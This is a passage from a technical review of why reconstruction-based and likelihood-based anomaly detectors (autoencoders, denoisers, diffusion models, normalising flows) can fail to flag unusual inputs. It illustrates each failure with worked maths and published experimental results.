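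The paper defines the error as a mean over pixels, but these numbers can't all be on that scale, because a mean squared error can't exceed 1 if every pixel lies between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The larger figures may be sums over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, in which case 8.47 corresponds to a plausible mean of about 0.011. If the smaller figures are sums too, the comparison holds, and the best normal image has about 600 times the error of the non-digit in the first model and 73 times in the second. But if the smaller figures are means, the non-digit's error of 0.014 becomes about 11 when summed, which is higher than the best normal image's error.

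Even on a common scale, the comparison favours the non-digit. The decoder made the non-digit from two numbers, so the autoencoder copies it perfectly whenever the encoder recovers those numbers. A real 4 contains small irregularities that two numbers can't record, so some error always remains. An ordinary-looking 4 produced by the decoder might also have a lower error than every real one. The experiment is still evidence of a flaw, because the decoder can produce shapes that aren't digits and the network then copies them well.

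Some of the low-error areas were harmless. At the edge of the 1s, Bouman and Heskes found an area that decoded into a diagonal 1, which is unusual but should be accepted by a detector. The failures also didn't appear in every run. They depended on the random seed and on which digits counted as normal, and in some runs a low-error area disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that a network's future failures can't be predicted from normal data alone, and they recommend searching a trained network for anomalies with low error before using it.

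The experiment shows that an ordinary image autoencoder can accept an image that is clearly not a digit. We can't use the experiment to estimate how often this would happen in practice, because the search selected anomalies for their low error.

### Gaps in the data

The mixture of a 0 and a 1 lies between two kinds of normal input. Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) argue in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* that autoencoders tend to fill such gaps. For example, they trained a network on a bowl-shaped surface with the bottom missing. Its errors in copying points from the missing part were much smaller than its largest errors at the rim, where it had to extrapolate.

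They also imitated a "bump hunt", in which physicists search for a new particle by looking for an excess of collisions at a particular mass. Each simulated collision produced three particles, whose energies and momenta make up 12 numbers. The laws of physics let only five of these vary independently, so the autoencoder had a five-feature bottleneck. The training data left out every collision in which the squared mass of a certain pair of particles was within 10% of 0.25. The anomalies were collisions in which that squared mass was exactly 0.25.

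The network copied these anomalies about as well as normal collisions, although its training data contained nothing like them. A threshold of 0.01 flagged about 7 in 10,000 anomalies and 3 in 10,000 normal collisions. Changing the number of features in the bottleneck didn't help. With more than five, the anomalies looked less anomalous than the normal data, and with fewer, both had large errors.

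### Why some normal inputs must have high error

An autoencoder can also make the opposite mistake and copy normal inputs badly, and for some shapes of data this is unavoidable. Photographs of a machine part at every angle through a full turn form a loop, because the last photograph is almost the same as the first. The simplest loop is a circle of radius 1. An autoencoder with a one-feature bottleneck can't copy every point on this circle accurately, even though a single number, the angle, identifies each point.

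But the angle jumps from 360° back to 0° at some point on the circle, and a network built from the usual activation functions is continuous, so its features can't jump. Let e(φ) be the feature for the point at angle φ, and compare opposite points on the circle using

D(φ) = e(φ) − e(φ + 180°)

Let D(φ) be the feature at angle φ minus the feature at the opposite point on the circle. Going halfway round swaps the two points, so D(φ + 180°) = −D(φ). Since D is continuous and changes sign, it must be zero somewhere. At that angle, the two opposite points have the same feature, so the decoder gives the same output for both. The points are 2 units apart, so the output is at least 1 unit from one of them. Every continuous autoencoder with one feature therefore has a squared error of at least 1 somewhere on the circle, which is no better than returning the centre. More training or a wider network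 can't remove this error.

Batson and colleagues trained such a network on 1,000 evenly spaced points. It copied most of the circle well but broke at one place, where the error was about 1,000 times that of a typical point. The points there were not unusual, and the location depended on chance in the starting weights and training. The break persisted when they changed the width, the depth, the activation function and the training algorithm. When they made the training data sparse on one part of the circle, the break moved there.

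Kvalheim and Sontag (2023), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, prove that autoencoders work "up to small errors" even when the shape of the data makes perfect reconstruction impossible. On the circle, some arc will always be copied badly, but it can be made as short as one likes. If the arc holds 1% of the normal data, it will cause a detector to wrongly flag up to about 1% of normal inputs. That rate may be tolerable, but the detector would flag the same inputs each time, so a part lying at one particular angle would always fail inspection.

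A second feature removes the break on the circle, but it also removes the bottleneck, because each point has only two coordinates. In the test by Batson and colleagues, the network then learned to copy the whole disc inside the circle. A detector would accept the centre as normal, even though it is 1 unit from every normal point. In higher dimensions, extra features don't always help. The possible orientations of a solid object vary in three ways, and five features are enough in principle to represent them, but the network still couldn't copy them well with five.

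Both mistakes can occur together. Batson and colleagues trained a network with two features on points from a sphere, leaving out a band around the equator. The network usually broke at one point on the equator but copied the rest of the missing band well, so most of the unseen points still passed as normal.

### How often do natural anomalies pass?

Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the MNIST autoencoder that Bouman and Heskes had trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, and tested it on the other seven digits, which nobody had selected for low reconstruction error. It detected these anomalies with an AUROC of 0.866. Widening the bottleneck from two features to nine raised the AUROC to 0.893, which suggests that two features were too few to reconstruct the normal digits well. The network was therefore a useful detector on average, despite the non-digits that Bouman and Heskes had found.

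The average hides large differences between digits. The autoencoder with nine features copied 8s badly but 1s well. Yamaç and colleagues explain the 1s as combinations of directions found in the normal digits, like the diagonal position of the drill. Another possible reason is that a 1 has little ink, so even a poor copy differs from the original in only a few pixels.

A plain autoencoder did much worse in their test on photographs. They trained it on clean, high-quality images and used degraded ones as anomalies. It detected added noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC was only 0.568 for blur, 0.440 for rain and 0.295 for underwater images. The average over all 16 test settings was 0.504, no better than chance. The network had learned to copy almost anything smooth. Its typical error per pixel was about 0.07% of the brightness range for both clean images and the most strongly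 blurred ones.

In both tests, the plain autoencoder was a baseline for the paper's new methods, so more tuning might improve its results. But even with an AUROC of 0.866, an engineer who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand might miss most of the unfamiliar digits.

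## Does training favour copying the input or recalling the training examples?

The autoencoder that copied blurred photographs as accurately as clean ones had nearly learned the identity map, f(x) = x, which returns every input unchanged. The identity map fits any training set perfectly but can't detect anomalies. A network can fit the training set just as well by recall, which means returning the stored training example nearest to the input. The reconstruction error is then the squared distance to that example. This error grows in every direction away from the training data, so a detector based on recall would detect the overheated oven that a linear autoencoder misses.

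Recall also causes false alarms on new normal inputs. Since every training photograph has an error of zero, an engineer who set the threshold from the training errors would reject every new bracket. She could instead set it from a second batch of intact brackets, but turning a bracket by one degree may change more pixels than a hairline crack does, and then no threshold would let her accept the turned bracket and reject the cracked one.

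### A linear network with no bottleneck

In a linear network we can work out which of the two training produces. Suppose an input has n values and the network computes f(x) = Ax, where A is an n × n matrix of weights. Nothing stops A from becoming the identity matrix I. We train on k examples x₁, …, xₖ with the loss ½ Σ ‖Axᵢ − xᵢ‖². Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step γ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient is (A − I)S, where S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, so each step replaces A with

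A − γ(A − I)S

Subtracting this from I shows that each step multiplies I − A by I − γS. If all the weights start at zero, then after t steps

I − A = (I − γS)ᵗ

Applying the left side to an input gives the part of the input that the copy leaves out. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the missing fraction is (1 − γλ)ᵗ. This shrinks to zero if λ is positive and γ is small enough. In directions perpendicular to every training example, λ is zero, so the missing fraction stays at 1. A therefore converges to the projection onto the span of the training examples. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019) give this derivation in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* and call the result memorisation, because the network can output only combinations of training examples.

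To see how much of an unfamiliar input the network copies, take an isotropic one, which is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, each of n perpendicular directions holds 1/n of its squared length. If no training example is a combination of the others, the examples span k directions and the network loses the other n − k. The mean reconstruction error is therefore

(1 − k/n) ‖x‖²

With 3,000 photographs of 65,536 pixels each, the network loses about 95% of the squared length of an isotropic input. With 60,000 it loses about 8%, and with 65,536 it copies every possible image. The architecture and training procedure are the same in all three cases, so the change from recall to copying comes only from the more varied data.

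A second photograph of the same bracket in the same position adds nothing to k, and a nearly identical one adds a direction that the network learns very slowly. After fifty steps, the missing fraction is 0.5% if γλ is 0.1, but 95% if γλ is 0.001. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as having fewer examples. The formula is also a poor guide to a particular crack, because real anomalies don't point in random directions.

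### What the starting weights leave behind

Gradient descent changes only what A does to inputs in the span of the training examples, so outside the span the starting weights survive. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, prove this for a single training example. They split an input into x∥, the part along the example, and x⊥, the part perpendicular to it. After training, the output is

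f(x) = x∥ + Rx⊥

where R is the matrix of starting weights. If R is zero, the error is ‖x⊥‖², as before. If R is the identity, the training error is zero from the outset, so no weight ever changes and the network copies everything. If the entries of R are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n, Rx⊥ is noise with the same average squared length as x⊥, and the mean error is 2‖x⊥‖². A random start therefore makes unfamiliar inputs easier to flag than a start at zero, although it does the same to any new normal input with a perpendicular part.

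Radhakrishnan and colleagues extended the projection result to a single layer followed by an activation function φ. The outputs then lie in what they call the nonlinear span, which is constructed by inverting φ on each training image, taking every weighted sum of the results and applying φ again. The proof requires fewer examples than pixels, weights that start at zero, brightnesses strictly between 0 and 1, and a separately adjusted step size for each example. Each pixel must also stay on one side of φ(0) across all the training images. For a sigmoid, φ(0) is mid-grey, so a pixel that is dark in one training image could not be bright in another.

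Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2020), in *Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders*, avoid that restriction by letting the network become infinitely wide. They analyse two-layer ReLU autoencoders with random starting weights, inputs of length 1 and a learning rate below a fixed limit. They also assume that the network's kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs derived from its gradients, has no zero eigenvalue on the training data. Under these conditions the output for a new input is a weighted combination of the training examples plus a remainder from the starting weights. For one training example x and a new input x′, long training gives

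c·x + f₀(x′) − c·f₀(x)

where f₀ is the untrained network. The weight c depends only on the angle θ between the two inputs, in radians:

c = cos θ · (1 − θ/π) + sin θ / 2π

It is 1 when the inputs are identical, 0.47 when they are 60 degrees apart and 0.16 when they are at a right angle. So even an input at a right angle to the training example produces a faint image of that example, mixed with noise. Like the linear networks with small k, these networks recall the example rather than copy the input.

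The opposite happens if the decoder reuses the encoder's weights, a common way to save memory. Nguyen and colleagues prove that such a network approaches the identity map before any training, and that the number of hidden units it needs is proportional to n divided by the permitted error. Each hidden unit has a random weight vector w and contributes w · ReLU(wᵀx) to the output. These contributions average x/2 over many random vectors, so a decoder that doubles the average returns the input.

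### Training examples as attractors

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tested these ideas on deeper networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues repeatedly fed an autoencoder's output back in as its next input. They trained a ten-layer network on 100 points from a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, then started from 1,000 evenly spaced points. Most of these ended at a training point. Such a training point is called an attractor because any input close enough to it moves towards it with repeated passes. A 14-layer network trained on 20 handwritten digits needed only one pass to turn arbitrary images into training digits.

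Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, stored 500 small photographs as attractors in a ten-layer network with 1,024 units per layer. They then applied the network repeatedly, starting from 40,000 other photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and every end point they found was one of the 500. In another experiment they trained networks of different sizes on 100 handwritten digits and counted how many of the digits became attractors.

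| Layers | 128 units per layer | 256 units per layer | 512 units per layer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

The larger networks were drawn more strongly towards the training examples, although they might have been expected to behave more erratically between them because they can represent more functions. Fitting the data perfectly does not by itself produce attractors. For networks with one hidden layer and a single training example, the paper proves that infinitely many choices of weights fit the example exactly without making it an attractor. It also derives the weights that gradient descent reaches from certain symmetric starting points. With two sigmoid units, for instance, each pass through the trained network shrinks a small deviation from the example to 0.263 of its size.

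An attractor can still be useless for detection, because one pass may barely move a nearby input towards it. If an input differs from a training example by a small δ and one pass shrinks the difference to λδ, the reconstruction error is (1 − λ)²δ². With λ = 0.263 the error is 54% of the squared deviation. With λ = 0.99 it is only 0.01%, although the example is still an attractor and a few hundred passes will lead to it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for any k training examples with n values each, some two-layer ReLU network with (k + 1)n hidden units has all of them as attractors and yet copies inputs from the data distribution with arbitrarily small average error. In a network that stored 2,000 digits, one pass could return an unseen digit apparently unchanged, while repeated passes ended at a training digit. A detector that repeated the passes until the output stopped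 changing would measure the distance to a stored example, but it would also have the false alarms that come with recall.

### Depth and filter size

Zhang and colleagues trained bottleneck-free networks on a single image, a handwritten 7, and then tested them on other digits, pictures of clothing and artificial patterns. Deep fully connected networks returned the 7 for every input. Shallow ones returned noise for unfamiliar inputs, as expected from the theorem on starting weights.

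By contrast, convolutional networks with filters of 5 by 5 pixels and up to five layers copied almost every image fairly accurately, apart from some faults at the borders, even though they had trained on a single image of a 7. With 20 layers, they returned the 7 instead. At depths in between, they produced something like an outline of the input.

The formula for linear networks helps to explain the copying. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch, so the formula should count patches rather than images. A digit of 28 by 28 pixels provides 784 patches of 25 pixels each, so in effect n is 25 and k can be as large as 784. Zhang and colleagues prove that a one-layer convolutional network is certain to learn the identity map if the patches of its training image span patch space. One bracket photograph provides 65,536 patches, so a shallow network trained on a single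 intact bracket could learn to copy cracks.

When Zhang and colleagues enlarged the filters until each one covered the whole image, even a five-layer network tended strongly towards returning the 7. Smaller training images, which provide fewer patches, also pushed networks towards recall. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that a linear convolutional network with 3 by 3 filters needs at least s − 1 layers to memorise arbitrary images of s by s pixels, or 255 layers for the bracket photographs. This is because projecting onto a stored image requires every output pixel to depend on every input pixel, and each layer carries information only one pixel further. Networks that shrink the image between layers can memorise with far fewer layers.

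The amount of data also mattered. The 20-layer convolutional design that returned the 7 after training on one digit learned a reasonable approximation of the identity map when trained on 60,000 digits. A ten-layer fully connected network trained on the same 60,000 digits copied new digits well but failed on images that did not resemble digits, so it would have been the more useful anomaly detector of the two.

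### The identity shortcut

A manufacturer with many products would rather train one detector for all of them than one for each. You et al. (2022), who built a detector called UniAD for this purpose, reported that reconstruction networks trained on many product classes at once tend to copy their input, including any anomalies. This failure is known as the identity shortcut.

The formula for linear networks gives one reason to expect more copying when training covers more products. Suppose each image consists of 1,000 numbers, and the images of each product span 60 directions not shared with any other product. A linear network trained on one product loses on average 94% of the squared length of an isotropic input, while one trained on 15 products loses 10%. Copying also fits all 15 products with a single rule, whereas recall requires storing examples of each.

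Cai and colleagues (2024) replied that a small enough bottleneck prevents the shortcut. A bottleneck with fewer dimensions than the images certainly rules out the identity map, because no continuous encoder can then give every image its own code. If the inputs are isotropic with n dimensions, a linear network with d features loses on average at least a fraction 1 − d/n of their squared length, however many products it trains on.

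But a network can fail to copy most inputs and still copy the anomalies that matter, as the digit autoencoder with a two-feature bottleneck did. The bottleneck also has to be wide enough for all the normal products. In the example, a linear network needs 900 features to copy all 15 products exactly, and at that width the shortcut is available again. A nonlinear network might need far fewer features, because it does not have to copy mixtures of products. So Cai and colleagues' remedy depends on how well the network can separate the products.

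Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler point out that if generalisation means low error on unseen inputs, the identity map generalises perfectly without any training. They suggest asking instead whether an autoencoder can restore corrupted versions of its training examples, which the identity map can't do.

### Training with noise

A denoising autoencoder trains on a similar task. It has to recover a clean image from a copy with random noise of standard deviation σ added to each pixel. Returning the input unchanged now leaves all the noise in, so the squared error summed over n pixels averages nσ², or about 655 for 65,536 pixels and a σ of 0.1. The best linear denoiser scales the input by v/(v + σ²) along each direction in which the data vary independently, where v is the variance of the data in that direction. At the same σ, it keeps 99% of the input in a direction with a variance of 1 and nothing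 in a direction where the normal data never vary.

Diffusion models, which generate images, are built on denoisers. They start from pure noise and remove a little of it at a time until an image is left. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why a model that did this optimally for its training set could only recall. The best denoiser for a finite set of images returns an average of them, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced the noisy input y:

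f(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose the training set contains only −1 and 1, and y is 0.2. If σ is 1, the two weights are similar and the output is about 0.2. If σ is 0.2, nearly all the weight falls on 1 and the output is 0.9999. As the noise decreases, the denoiser's output approaches a single training example, so the model can generate only training examples. *Implicit Regularisation in Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts this with supervised learning, where a network that fits its training data exactly may still predict well on new data.

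Trained diffusion models do produce new images, so they must fall short of the best denoiser in some useful way. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained denoisers on between 1 and 100,000 photographs of faces and observed the change from recalling training images to producing new ones. With up to 100 faces, the networks generated near-copies of their training images. With 1,000, the results resembled a training face but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the denoising error was the same on training and test faces.

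They also trained pairs of networks on sets with no face in common, then started both networks in each pair from the same noise. Networks trained on small sets each produced a face from their own set, but two networks trained on 100,000 faces each produced nearly the same new face. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) reports that such agreement is robust across architectures and training procedures. Some diffusion models add fresh noise at each step of generation, and Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, found that this noise can determine whether the networks agree. The added noise matters most when an image's broad structure is settled but its exact content is not.

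Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge that two networks can agree and both be wrong, since they define generalisation as independence from the particular training sample. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) defines it as a combination of novelty (the outputs are not copies of training images) and fidelity (they match the true distribution). Neither definition covers OOD inputs. Given a photograph of a bracket, a model of faces that satisfies both definitions could either copy it or turn it into a face.

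In an experiment closer to this question, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on simple artificial images that could vary in only a few ways. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only those variations and removes everything else. The trained networks came close to this, but they also kept part of the input in other directions, which corresponded to wavy patterns along edges and across smooth areas. This came from the networks' inductive bias, not from the training images. A crack also has edges, so part of it might survive denoising for the same reason.

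Researchers disagree about why diffusion models change from recalling training images to producing new ones. *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance* (2025) lists several proposals, including these wavy patterns, interpolation between training images and biases that come from the noise. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) proves that, in a two-layer ReLU denoiser, recall corresponds to storing raw training images in the weights, which concentrates activity in a few hidden units. Activity is more evenly spread when the network instead captures local statistics of the data. The paper finds both patterns in large image generators and attributes the mixture to unbalanced training data. If detectors behave the same way, one trained on thousands of brackets and a dozen hinges might recall the hinges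 while generalising to new brackets.

Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, tested denoisers on lightly corrupted faces, which is closer to how a detector would use one. They added a little noise to a face, denoised it, then repeated both steps on the result. A network trained on ten faces moved unseen faces far from the originals on the first pass but changed them little on the second, which suggests that the network had replaced them with training faces. A network trained on 100,000 faces moved both training and unseen faces towards the clean originals and showed no sign of storing individual images.

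Even the large networks were unreliable at low noise. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, denoising at a σ of 0.05 brought the image hardly any closer to the original, and at lower σ it moved the image further away. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces also changed nearly clean faces differently. At a σ of 0.001, the cosine similarity between their changes was only 0.55, where 1 would mean the same direction. A detector that adds very little noise would therefore pick up differences that come from the network rather than from the input. However, all the test images were faces, so the experiments don't show what the networks would do with anything else.

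### Recalling patches instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli offer an account of how convolutional diffusion models avoid recalling whole images. They assume that the network changes each pixel based only on the patch around it, and that it applies the same rule at every location. They then derive the best denoiser under these two restrictions. It has the same form as the ideal denoiser, but it compares patches instead of whole images, and a patch can match a training patch from anywhere in any image. In the finished image, each pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles the patch around it.

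The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can generate only those two. The denoiser restricted to patches of 3 by 3 pixels can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size, even though the denoiser recalls each patch from the training images.

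Given the same starting noise, the theory predicts the individual images that trained networks generate. For one type of convolutional network, the median r², the share of variation explained, was between 0.90 and 0.96 on four standard sets of small images. Kamb and Ganguli fitted only the patch size to the trained networks, and it shrinks to less than about five pixels in the late stages of generation. This explains why such networks make familiar errors like drawing trousers with three legs, because whether one part of the image becomes a leg does not depend on what distant parts become. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser.

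A patch-based denoiser used as a detector would catch some faults and miss others. No training patch contains a crack, so the denoiser would replace a crack with the nearest patch of clean steel, and the reconstruction error would reveal the fault. A missing screw hole leaves plain steel, which is common in the training photographs, so the denoiser would leave that area unchanged and the bracket would pass.

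A network that also uses each patch's location might detect the missing hole. If the brackets always lie in the same position, every training patch from the hole's location shows a hole, so the denoiser would put one back. Kamb and Ganguli found that one of their networks used location when trained on faces, possibly because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph. On the other three sets of images, the same architecture used location only near the borders.

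## Does modelling the probability of the data solve the problem?

A network can copy every possible input with zero error, but a probability density must integrate to 1, so a model that raises the density in one region must lower it in another. This makes density look like a safer score than reconstruction error. In likelihood-based detection, the engineer trains a model that computes a density p(x), called the likelihood in this literature, for any photograph x. Training maximises the average of log p(x) over the normal data. The engineer then flags every photograph whose density falls below a threshold.

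One common choice is a normalising flow, an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list z of the same length. Training makes these lists look like draws from a standard Gaussian, in which all the numbers are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where p_z is the Gaussian density. The last term measures how much f stretches the space around x. It is there because a density is probability per unit of volume, so stretching changes it.

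### House numbers score above the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They computed the density that the model gave to images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They did the same with a flow trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST). The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so lower numbers mean higher density.

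| Training data | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

In both cases the detector would rank the anomalies as more normal than the normal data. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension means that the log-likelihood of a house-number image is about 3,300 bits higher on average. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

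The same error occurred in two other kinds of model, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models didn't help. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because the house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. If a flow trained on brackets behaved the same way, it would score an all-black photograph, such as one taken with the lens cap on, as more normal than any bracket.

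Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the variance of the pixels. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian, so that log p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant in each dimension. For inputs with mean 0 and variance v, the average log p(x) is then −v/2 plus the same constant. If the normal data have a variance of 1 and some faded images have a variance of 0.8, the faded images average 0.1 higher per dimension, or about 307 higher over 3,072 dimensions. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. Summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, their variance in the three colour channels is 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

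For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, the paper derives an approximate formula that predicts house numbers will get the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. The paper acknowledges that the approximation is crude, but the formula correctly predicted that moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey would raise its likelihood.

### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Low variance explains why a simple bell-shaped model would assign a high likelihood to house numbers, but a flow with millions of weights could in principle learn that CIFAR-10 contains none. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the networks to find out why flows don't learn this.

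Glow and a similar flow called RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the pixels unchanged and uses them to compute a shift t and a scale s for each of the others:

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

Each s adds to log p(x), so training favours large values. But a large s also pushes y away from zero, which lowers its Gaussian density, unless x + t was already close to zero. The layer can therefore raise log p(x) most when −t accurately predicts the pixel x. If the typical prediction error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the layer can stretch x + t ten times as much without making y larger, which adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the log density for each pixel it predicts.

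In the standard design, the two groups of pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so each pixel the flow predicts has known neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whatever the picture shows. A flow trained only on clothing could therefore easily predict the pixels of handwritten digits, and it gave the digits a high density.

Kirichenko and colleagues then split the images into top and bottom halves, which removes most of these neighbours. The first layer of a flow trained on clothing predicted the bottom half poorly, but the later layers' predictions were almost perfect, even on digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used this to recover the top half.

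The requirement that the density integrate to 1 doesn't prevent any of this. Nearly all possible images look like noise, so a flow can raise the density of every smooth image by lowering that of the noise. The training objective doesn't prevent it either. Its best solution puts all the density on the training images, which would be pure recall, and trained flows are nowhere near that. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that infinitely many distributions give any worse value of the objective, since moving density around outside the training set doesn't change the value. The flow's inductive bias therefore determines where that density goes.

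Two of their experiments support this explanation. Flows trained explicitly to give one dataset a high likelihood and another a low one succeeded, so capacity was not the obstacle. Narrowing the networks that compute s and t also made flows trained on clothing better at detecting digits, although the data and the objective were the same. The flows failed in a similar way to the shallow convolutional networks that were trained on a single 7 and then copied every other image. In both cases the model learned a local rule that also holds for anomalies.

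### Simple images

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) proposes that likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is. The paper measures complexity by L(x), the size of the image after lossless compression with a standard method such as PNG, expressed in bits per dimension like the log likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log likelihood across all the paper's datasets was below −0.9. The compressor alone, without any training on CIFAR-10, would have ranked the images in almost the same order.

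They also made images of random noise progressively simpler by averaging blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose at every step. But averaging k by k blocks of independent pixels also divides the pixel variance by k². The experiment therefore can't show whether the likelihood rose because the images were simpler or because their variance was lower, which is the explanation Nalisnick and colleagues give.

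The two explanations have a common form. If the anomalies have distribution q, their average log density under the model is

E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

Here H(q) is the entropy of the anomalies, which is low if they are all simple or similar, and KL(q‖p) measures how far their distribution is from the model's. If their entropy is low enough, anomalies can therefore have a high average density even though they differ from the normal data. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on an entropy-based account of this kind by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem.

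To correct for complexity, Serrà and colleagues subtract it:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and a high score indicates an anomaly. Suppose a photograph of a bracket takes 2 bits per dimension under the model and 3 under the compressor, so its score is −1. If a photograph of the lens cap takes 0.5 under the model and 0.1 under the compressor, its score is 0.4, so the detector can flag it even though the model assigns it a high density.

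| Images compared with the CIFAR-10 training set | AUROC, density alone | AUROC, corrected score |
|---|---:|---:|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other classes) | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 |

These figures are for Glow. The correction fixes the worst failure, but the last row shows that part of the remaining improvement is misleading. New CIFAR-10 images are normal and should score 0.5, but they score 0.618, so some of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 must reflect the difference between training images and new ones. With another model, PixelCNN++, the corrected score was 0.535 for CIFAR-100 and 0.514 for new CIFAR-10 images, so it hardly detected the new classes. A hairline crack might go undetected for the same reason, because it barely changes how well a photograph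 compresses.

### The densest point is not a typical one

A year after their first paper, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that the rule for flagging inputs might be at fault. In high dimensions, the regions where a density is highest can contain almost none of the probability.

The squared length of a sample from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is the sum of 3,072 squared values, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean 3,072 and standard deviation √6,144, or about 78, so nearly every sample has a squared length within 300 of 3,072, which puts it about 55 from the origin. The density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so it is highest at the origin, where it is e¹⁵³⁶ (about 10⁶⁶⁷) times the density at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the origin, because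 there is so much more space at a distance of about 55 that it outweighs the lower density there.

An input is typical if its value of −log p(x) is close to the average for the distribution, which is the entropy H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the Gaussian, the left side is half the difference between ‖x‖² and 3,072. At the origin it is 1,536, or 39 standard deviations of the log density. A detector based on typicality therefore rejects the origin, even though a detector based on density accepts it as the most normal point. Images of house numbers may be a similar case. Models trained on CIFAR-10 assign them a high density but never generate anything that looks like a house number.

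Given a batch of inputs, the test compares their average log density with that of the training data. It sets ε using random batches of normal data held back from training. Suppose the anomalies come from a Gaussian with a variance of 0.98 instead of 1. Their log density is on average about 31 higher than that of normal data. This is less than the standard deviation for a single input, which is 39, so the test can't reliably flag a single anomaly. For the average of 25 inputs, the standard deviation is only about 8, so a difference of 31 is obvious.

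However, a factory rarely gets cracked brackets in batches of 25, and Kirichenko and colleagues object that anomalies rarely come in batches in most other applications either. They also note that the test can't detect anomalies whose likelihoods are distributed like those of the normal data. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves report that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model.

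Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on what one measures. In the Gaussian example, the test measures length. If it measured the average of the 3,072 coordinates instead, the origin would look typical, because a sample's average is almost always close to 0. If 0 stands for mid-grey, the point (1, 1, …, 1) is a blank image of a lighter grey. Its squared length is exactly the expected 3,072, so it passes the length test. But its coordinates average 1, which is 55 standard deviations from the expected average of 0.

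### A perfect density in the wrong coordinates

The explanations so far leave open whether a better model of the data would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the true density can fail to identify anomalies, because it depends on how the data are represented.

Suppose a factory makes steel pellets with diameters x between 0 and 1 mm, and the true density of the diameters is 2x. Large pellets are more common, so a detector that flags the least dense 1% flags those under 0.1 mm. Now suppose the factory records weights instead, in units where a pellet of 1 mm weighs 1. The weight is x³. This conversion spreads the large pellets apart and squeezes the small ones together, so we have to divide the density by the stretching factor 3x²:

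2x / 3x² = 2 / 3x

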